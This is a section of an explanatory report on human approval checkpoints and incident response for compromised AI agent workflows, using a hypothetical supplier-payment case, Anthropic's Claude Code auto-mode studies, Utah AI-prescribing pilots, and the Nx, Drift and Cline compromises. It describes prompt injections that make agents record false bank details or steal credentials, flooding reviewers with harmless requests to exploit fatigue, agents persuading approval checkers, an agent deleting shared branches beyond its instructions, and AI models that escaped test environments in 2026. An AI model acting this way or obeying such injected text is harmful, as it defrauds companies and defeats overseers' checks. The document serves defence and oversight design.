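Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to open a supplier's message and compare it with A's note. Reviewing each hour's 60 messages takes 180 minutes, so it would occupy three people without breaks. Reviewing only the six that announce new bank details takes 18 minutes.

This comparison could expose all 24 false numbers in the eight-hour example, because the suppliers' messages contain their real numbers. It would not expose a message from a thief posing as a supplier. The ten-minute confirmation call is meant to catch that.

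The company could also place checkpoints later in the workflow. The table assumes that every item takes three minutes and that genuine changes lead to as many payments and reports as false changes do.

| What people review | Items an hour | Minutes an hour | What a rejection can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message at entry | 60 | 180 | The false record and everything based on it |
| Bank-detail changes at entry | 6 | 18 | The false record and everything based on it |
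| Every handover that follows from those changes | 42 | 126 | Whatever comes after that handover |
| Payments and reports that use changed accounts | 18 | 54 | That payment or report, but not the false record |
| A random 10% of changes, after the fact | 0.6 | About 2 | Later damage only |

Reviewing every handover takes seven times as long as reviewing the changes at entry, because each change leads to several later items. Later reviewers may also compare an invoice with a register that already contains the false number.

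A checkpoint just before an irreversible action takes more work than one at entry, but it covers more of the routes a compromise can take. It would also hold a payment to a fictitious supplier that never passed through the bank-detail check. The company can use the reversibility classes described earlier to help choose which actions to hold.

Sampling can only limit how long a fault continues. If a clerk checks a random 10% of changes as they happen, the first false record they check will be, on average, the tenth one made, a little over three hours into the attack. About 20 payments will have gone to the thief by then.

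Wherever the checkpoint is, something other than the agent should trigger it, since a compromised agent could fail to ask for approval. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the six agencies' guidance recommends human control points throughout a workflow and warns against letting the AI decide when to check in.

### Why reviewers approve bad requests

Reviewers often see only what the agent wrote about its own work. If the screen shows only A's note and buttons to approve or reject it, the reviewer sees a real supplier and a well-formed account number, and has no more reason than B to reject them. The screen also needs to show the supplier's message. In most of the 95 failed runs described earlier, evidence of the error was available but went unused, so it is unwise to rely on a busy reviewer to look for it.

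An agent's explanation can even make a check worse. The AI company Anthropic built an automated checker to approve the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker is not shown the agent's messages because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the checker did worse when it could read those messages and the results of the agent's tools. The checker was a model, but a persuasive explanation could mislead a person too.

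Requests can also be too vague to judge. If D asks "Approve today's payment run?", one click releases the false payments along with the genuine ones. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

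Rejecting a request is also more trouble than approving it, which takes a second and usually does no harm. A reviewer who says no has to find out what is wrong, explain the decision and perhaps keep a supplier waiting. If the request was genuine, the reviewer has caused the delay.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. Psychologists who studied it in the 1990s, in pilots using automated cockpit aids, distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite contradictory evidence, as a clerk would by approving A's number with the supplier's message open beside it. Approval fatigue is a related problem, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up.

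### Approval rates and error rates

For a long time, Claude Code asked for users' approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's engineers first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and someone who always clicks "yes" approves 100%. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably read the plans more carefully, although they may have rejected many because they wanted the work done differently.

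To measure the error rate, researchers have to plant requests they know are dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about.

Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

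Fatigue explains only part of the human error rate. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so they missed about five in six even when fresh. An attacker who controlled an agent could exploit this fatigue by sending many harmless requests before the dangerous one.

The testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

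These testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than people at work. But a plausible false account number is harder to recognise than an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The study is good evidence about people whom an agent keeps interrupting during other work, but weaker evidence about a clerk whose job is to check six account numbers an hour against the original messages.

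Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. An AI model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may account for some of the gap.

Many users avoid approval requests altogether. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These figures don't measure how well people decide when they review requests themselves.

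### Choosing which actions need approval

A company can reduce approval requests by asking only about certain actions, but a poor choice of actions lets attacks through. Waghmare and Sufi compared several rules for choosing them, using 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now well out of date. They could identify the action that carried out a successful attack in 29 runs. For each rule, they counted how many of those actions it would have held for approval and how often it would have interrupted harmless runs.

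| When the software asks | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions held (of 29) |
|---|---|---|
| Before actions rated as high severity | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any action that changes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| Before actions that are hard to undo, or that could send out data the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 |

The last rule held all 29 attack actions with only nine more requests than the second rule. Its advantage came entirely from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data, so that advantage might be smaller against other attacks.

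Holding an action stops it only if a reviewer then rejects it. If reviewers rejected 13.6% of the held actions, as in the coding study, they would stop about 4 of the 29. The tests of Flowsh described earlier assumed an approver who never made a mistake, so its results with human approval are probably too optimistic as well.

Even people who study the problem sometimes approve AI output in bulk. Sufi approved an AI's proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 tool ratings mentioned earlier. The researchers disclose the batch approvals and do not count them as independent agreement. They also found mistakes among the proposals, including one that did not account for a tool's option to write a file.

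### Utah's prescribing pilot

A checkpoint can also change as a company learns how well its AI performs. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
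2. For up to about 500 more patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Reports differ on how often reviews take place in the second stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's blog post, describes reviews at least weekly. ABC News also reports that two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage and that the third stage uses a 10% sample each month. A physician also reviews every case with a side effect or an escalation.

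In the first stage, a physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the patient may already be using the wrong cream, but the physician can tell them to stop and get the fault corrected before it affects others. Whether the review happens daily or weekly determines how long the patient goes on using the cream.

In the third stage, most patients get no routine review. They depend on noticing a problem themselves and reporting it, for example in the weekly check-ins that KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes. The sample can still reveal a fault that affects many people. If a physician reviews a random 10% of prescriptions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of *k* wrong ones is

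1 − 0.9^k

This is 10% for a single wrong prescription, 65% for ten and 90% for 22.

Before moving to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, ABC News reports. These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients is a small test. Even if none of them suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The agreement figure also measures how often physicians approve the AI's choice more than how often that choice is wrong, because a physician who sees it first may simply accept it. Having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's would be a stricter test.

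Lighter review is easier to defend here because the possible damage is limited. The AI prescribes only preapproved creams and other topical medicines, and it doesn't handle severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's output. The supplier-payment company has less reason to relax its review, since a false payment can be very large and the thief may move the money within hours.

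### Fewer checkpoints, or more of them

The coding study is good evidence for asking people fewer questions and giving them better information. A clerk who spends 18 minutes an hour on six bank-detail changes, with each supplier's message on the screen, should do much better than three people clicking through 60 notes. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for payments, but the decline over long sessions and the closer attention to plans both suggest it.

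The same study doesn't justify removing routine review without a replacement, because Anthropic replaced human approval with an automated check. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic says replacing careful manual review with auto mode is arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

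Such a checker would probably also miss the 48 false payments. It receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not what the agent's tools returned, so unlike a person with the original message, it can't determine whether an account number came from a genuine message.

Doctors' disagreements with AI also show what routine review can catch. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals, and agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. Many of the first reviewers' objections didn't hold up, but about 3% of renewals remained in dispute, and patients would have received those too without review. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended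 suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

Even a poor reviewer can be useful against an attack that keeps repeating. Suppose that a reviewer at the supplier-payment company catches only 13.6% of false records, and that each is a separate chance to notice something wrong. The probability of catching at least one of 24 is

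1 − 0.864²⁴ ≈ 0.97

On average, the first false record the reviewer catches would be about the seventh, roughly two and a half hours into the attack instead of eight. Catching it early helps only if the company treats the rejection as a sign that A may be compromised and doesn't just correct one number. The review also fails if the reviewer sees only A's notes, because they would then probably miss all 24 false records.

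Routine review can also find problems that nobody thought to classify as risky, like the "low-risk" proposal that brought down the cloud platform in Snyk's hypothetical example. The company could keep some routine review without hiring three people. Each hour, one full-time reviewer could check all six bank-detail changes in 18 minutes and spend the other 42 minutes on 14 of the remaining 54 messages, chosen at random. The company could occasionally add false records to the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches, with software that removes them before B can use them.

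## Stopping a live incident

When a reviewer at the supplier-payment company rejects a false account number, Agent A is probably still producing others, and payments based on earlier ones may be about to go out. The company has to stop the damage before it understands what happened, without destroying the evidence or causing new problems.

### The order of work

A sensible response has eight steps:

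1. Stop new external effects, by having the bank's interface refuse D's payments and the mail server refuse E's reports.
2. Hold everything that is waiting between agents, without deleting it.
3. Revoke the credentials that the compromised agent holds or could have exposed.
4. Preserve evidence, including the agents' contexts, their memories, the logs and the original messages.
5. Trace which outputs depend on the false ones.
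6. Warn the outside parties that received them.
7. Repair the records and the agents.
8. Resume in stages.

Stopping external effects comes first because the company may never be able to undo them. D makes a false payment every ten minutes on average. If engineers spent two hours finding out how the attacker had misled A before they blocked D, about 12 more payments would go to the thief. A would add six more false entries to the register in that time, but the company can correct those as long as nobody makes a payment based on them.

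The block has to be outside the agents, because telling D to stop paying only adds a sentence to its context, which doesn't prevent D from paying. The queue also needs its own hold. D may treat a refused payment as a temporary fault and keep trying, and lifting the block would then release every false payment at once.

Revoking a credential stops it from working. This matters most when an attacker has copied the credential and can use it from another computer, because pausing A would not affect that attacker. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists revoking leaked keys under containment. It lists rotating keys, which means issuing new ones, under the later work of removal and recovery. That order is right, because a new key given to an agent that is still compromised would soon leak too.

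Preserving evidence is the fourth step, and it comes before any repair. An agent's context may exist only in the working memory of a running program, so restarting A could erase the best record of what it read. Without that record, the company might never learn whether A followed an injected instruction or misread a page. Revoking A's credentials avoids this problem because it leaves the context in place.

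The company should make an exception to the sixth step and call the bank within the first few minutes, because a recall may work only until the thief moves the money. It can tell the bank that any payment made since the morning to a recently changed account may be fraudulent, and send the exact list later. The lenders can wait briefly for the tracing, but if it takes two days, telling them early that some figures are unreliable is better than sending a perfect correction after a lender has made its decision.

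### Who may stop the workflow

These steps are slow if the person who notices the fraud has to find someone with the authority to stop payments. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends assigning authority beforehand and gives a sample division of roles. In that sample, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, the legal team is consulted and the communications team is told. The legal team is accountable for statements to outsiders, and the communications team handles them.

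Asking lawyers before taking a model offline could be slow at three in the morning. The company could require this only for long shutdowns and let the engineer on duty block payments for an hour without asking anyone.

The framework's other containment measures include disabling tools, returning to an earlier model, limiting the rate of requests and adding human review. Returning to an earlier model would do little for the supplier-payment company, because the false numbers are in the register and A's model may work exactly as it did last month.

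Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends that organisations prepare a containment decision tree before an incident. It should cover what they can isolate without breaking production and what they stand to lose by doing nothing. He also recommends that they list in advance every credential and service account that their software uses.

The company can answer both questions with rough figures. Suppose that a false payment averages 5,000 euros, so that six an hour cost 30,000 euros, and that stopping all payments costs 1,500 euros an hour in staff time and late fees. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is genuine, stopping is worthwhile when

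p × 30,000 > 1,500

or when *p* is above 5%. Nineteen false alarms for each real one would be tolerable at that price. A payment due in thirty days can easily wait an hour, which is why the threshold is so low. It would be much higher for an agent that adds servers when a cloud platform gets busy, because stopping that agent at the wrong moment could itself take customers offline.

### Halting a workflow midway

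Stopping has another drawback that the calculation leaves out. A workflow usually has several jobs in progress, and a sudden halt can leave some of them half done. D might send a transfer to the bank and stop before recording it. The invoice then looks unpaid, and D or a clerk pays it again after the restart.

The company could let each agent finish its current job and take no new ones, which engineers call draining. This leaves fewer jobs half-finished, but the current job may be the harmful one. In the earlier example where genuine changes also lead to two payments each, half of D's payments to changed accounts are false, so letting D finish one carries a 50% chance of making a false payment.

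It seems better for the company to cut off payments and reports immediately but give B a few seconds to finish writing to the register. A complete false entry is easy to find and correct later, but a half-written one, with the supplier's new bank and its old account number, might not show up in a search.

After the halt, someone has to compare D's log with the bank's own list:

| In the bank's list | In D's log | What happened | What to do |
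|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | D never sent the payment | Leave the invoice open |
| Yes | No | D stopped before recording it | Record it and don't pay again |
| No | Yes | D recorded it before sending, or the bank refused it | Correct the log and leave the invoice open |
| Yes | Yes | D finished | Check the account, and ask for a recall if it is false |

The bank's list may be out of date, so a payment missing from it could still be pending. The company should not pay any of those invoices until the bank confirms that no payments are pending.

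Jobs with several outside steps are harder to stop cleanly. If a travel agent program has booked a flight but not the hotel when someone stops it, the company has to finish the trip or cancel the flight. A compensating action, such as cancelling the flight, is itself an external effect and needs a working credential, but by then the company has blocked external effects and revoked the credential. It therefore needs a separate recovery credential that a person holds and the ordinary agents can't use.

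### Repairing and resuming

Repairing the part that visibly failed is often not enough. Matsuoka explains that in dormant-instruction attacks like the one mentioned earlier, deleting the email that activates the instruction leaves the instruction in memory, and replacing the model leaves a malicious add-on in place. Blocking the destructive action may not stop the agent from passing the instruction to another agent with more access.

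The company should therefore list every place where A's influence could have lasted, including memories, settings, installed skills and scheduled jobs, and rebuild or check each one before A starts again.

It can then restart in stages. First, A reads messages and B writes to a copy of the register, and people compare the copy with the original messages. Next, D pays suppliers whose details have not changed since before the attack, which should release most of the waiting payments. Payments to changed accounts stay on hold until last, after a clerk has called the suppliers.

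The backlog will make this plan harder to follow. After an eight-hour halt, 480 messages are waiting and 60 more arrive each hour. If A can process 90 an hour, it reduces the queue by 30 an hour and needs 16 hours to catch up. The backlog also contains about 48 changes of bank details, which would keep a clerk busy for eight hours at ten minutes a call. Staff will be tempted to skip these calls, even though the company has the most reason to make them at this point.

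### Three compromises and their first repairs

Few public reports describe a live compromise passing through a chain of agents. Three well-documented incidents in other software are similar enough to test the order of response steps, because in each, automated systems accepted a trusted package or credential without anyone checking it. The table draws on accounts from the organisations involved and on Google's investigation of the second case. Times are US Eastern for Nx and US Pacific for Cline.

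| | Nx | Salesloft Drift | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others trusted | New versions of a programming package | Access tokens that connected a sales chatbot to customers' systems | A new version of a coding agent's command-line tool |
| What accepted it | Developers' computers and build systems | Customers' Salesforce databases and a few email accounts | Computers that installed or updated the tool |
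| Misuse began | 26 August 2025, 6:32 p.m. | 8 August 2025 | 17 February 2026, 3:26 a.m. |
| Main shutdown | Harmful versions removed at 10:44 p.m. and publishing access revoked before midnight | Tokens for Salesforce revoked on 20 August | Harmful version withdrawn after about eight hours and its publishing token revoked |
| What remained exposed | Secrets already copied from victims' computers | Other connections to the chatbot, and passwords in the stolen data | An unwanted program on computers that had installed the version |

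Nx is a set of software build tools that developers download from the public registry npm. Several days before the attack, its maintainers learned of a weakness in their release process. They removed it from the main branch, but an older branch still contained it, and the attacker used that branch to steal a publishing token.

The malicious versions searched each victim's computer for passwords and keys, partly by instructing AI coding agents already installed there. They then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site for storing code. Some victims never chose to install the new version, but an extension for their code editor fetched the latest version automatically. A user raised the alarm about two hours after the first malicious release.

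Removing the package stopped new infections, but the attackers still had the keys they had copied, so each victim had to revoke its own. Within days, attackers used stolen keys that still worked to make thousands of private code repositories public. The maintainers could contain their own release process in an evening, but they depended on people they didn't know to do the rest.

Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers, held tokens that gave it access to those companies' customer databases. Salesloft, which owns Drift, said an attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025 and later obtained the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. The tokens worked for the attacker just as they had for the chatbot. Google was aware of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

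On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce closed the route they knew about by revoking the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce. Eight days later, Google reported that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took the whole product offline on 5 September, 16 days after the first revocation.

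Warnings were slow too. Cloudflare, an internet services company and one of the victims, reported that the attacker copied its customer support records between 12 and 17 August. It learned this from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, three days after the revocation. Customers had pasted passwords and keys into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its own services among them. It replaced those tokens and informed its customers on 2 September. Customers had to change any other exposed passwords or keys themselves, and by the time they were told, the attacker could have had them for two weeks.

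The developers of Cline, a coding agent, had used another AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, which anyone could write. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed publicly that an attacker could use text in a bug report to steal Cline's release credentials. The developers removed the sorting agent the same day and began replacing the credentials, but they deleted the wrong publishing token. The exposed token still worked on 17 February, when someone used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the agent framework mentioned earlier. People downloaded that version about 4,000 times.

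OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was mild compared with what an attacker could have done with the same access. Withdrawing the version didn't uninstall OpenClaw from anyone's computer.

In all three cases, the first repair was incomplete. A list of credentials like the one Saul recommends would have helped at least with Drift and Cline, as would testing revoked credentials to confirm that they no longer worked.

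These incidents are famous partly because the first repairs failed, so they can't show how often first repairs fail. They also concern stolen credentials and altered software, which are easier to define than a false statement. The supplier-payment company could revoke all its credentials and still have 24 false account numbers in its register.

### The October 2026 key practices

In the summer of 2026, AI models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta left their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its advice on such incidents covers ten practices in five stages. "Super intelligence" is the US government's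 current term for AI in general.

| Stage | What the practices cover |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, and the readiness of staff and the organisation |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity, and checking and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence, and shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
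| Report | Coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public |

Much of the preparation is for stopping an agent quickly. The agencies recommend a written policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, with software that enforces it automatically. They also recommend mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity as soon as someone detects an incident or near-miss, and drills to practise using them. Where possible, agents should run on infrastructure that the organisation uses once and discards, which would leave fewer places for an instruction to survive a restart.

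The agencies want organisations to consult all ten practices throughout an incident, so the practices needn't be carried out in numbered order. The supplier-payment company should block D before collecting evidence, even though the practice on evidence comes before the one on shutdown. A research laboratory might reasonably collect evidence first if the agent is in a sealed test and can't reach anything outside.

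The agencies' recovery practice is to check and strengthen the containment before turning the system back on. This is a useful correction, because engineers naturally want to restart a system once they have found and fixed the fault. At the supplier-payment company, someone would have to show that D can no longer pay an unconfirmed account before anyone restarts A. They could do this by planting a false account in a test copy. Cleaning A alone would leave the company open to the next hostile attachment.

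Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the federal guidance encourages policies for when a company should take a model or test offline. It also calls for executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff brief them on the risks.

It makes sense to involve executives in the decision to restart, which can wait for a meeting, but they should approve emergency stops in advance.

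The guidance also cautions against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems, according to Johnson. But Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress that leading AI companies had come to rely almost exclusively on AI systems for this work in testing, because there was too much data for people to go through.

### How far the practices apply to workflows

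The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. In its announcement, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt them.

The central definition, that of a "control incident", fits an ordinary company less well. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA say they treat actions resulting from a prompt injection as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident.

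By that definition, the company would treat the attack on Agent A primarily as a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident, because A did what the attacker's paragraph told it to do. Cybersecurity incidents already include threats to the integrity of information. A misread digit may fit neither definition because it breaks no policy and involves no attacker, but it can also send money to the wrong account.

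A company that has just found a false account number would do better to use the same stopping procedure whatever the cause, and work out later whether the model misbehaved or someone misused it. Making that distinction is reasonable for a laboratory investigating its own model.

### CISA's guidance on faster attacks

Another CISA alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), issued at the end of November, concerns attackers who use AI agents to break into networks. CISA has responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The agency finds that these tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they look for.

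*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) presents the alert as a call for speed. CISA doesn't use that phrase, but several of its recommendations would save time. The most useful is to name the people responsible for each system and authorise them to take containment actions the organisation has already approved and tested. An untested action can fail or cause damage. For example, the supplier-payment company might discover during a real attack that its block on payments also stops staff wages.

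CISA also asks organisations to practise collecting evidence, including disk images, files and captures of working memory, so that they can do it quickly. Engineers can't repair a system until they have finished copying it, so faster collection lets them start sooner. Logs should go to a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. Much of the evidence is then already out of the compromised system's reach, which leaves less to collect during the incident.

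The alert recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, but neither would have appeared at the supplier-payment company. Because the alert is about intruders, its preparation advice applies to a compromised workflow much better than its warning signs do.

### Help for victims outside the company

The incident-reporting practices cover affected parties, and the agencies recommend that organisations set up channels for outsiders to report incidents and provide information. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) nevertheless argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

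This criticism is reasonable because the guidance is mainly for the organisation that runs the agent, which knows what the agent did and can switch it off. A victim may not know that anything has happened, and can't stop an agent on someone else's computers. It often can't respond until the other organisation warns it, and that organisation may be worried about lawsuits and its reputation. A voluntary practice gives the victim no right to be told within any particular time.

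The Drift case shows the same dependence, though no rogue agent was involved. Each organisation in the chain had to investigate before it could warn the next, so the delays added up.

On the other hand, the agencies were writing for AI developers, and other guidance already covers victims of break-ins. A company that finds an intruder in its network should close the route the intruder used and change its passwords, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. But the company lacks information that only the agent's operator has. A useful warning would give the times of the first and last harmful actions, the accounts or records involved, and the credentials the agent used. It would also state whether the operator knows that the agent has been stopped or only believes so.

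The supplier-payment company should give its lenders the same kind of notice. It should list the 24 reports, with the wrong figures and the right ones, so that each lender can find the decisions it based on the wrong figures. A lender couldn't do that from a general warning such as "Some of our recent reports may contain errors."

The division of duties among model developers, deployers and users is still unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer coordination and responsibilities among these groups as future work, along with an update of the agency's general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents. Until those duties are clearer, a company that connects its agents to other organisations can write the duty to warn into its contracts, with a deadline in hours and a named person to call on each side.
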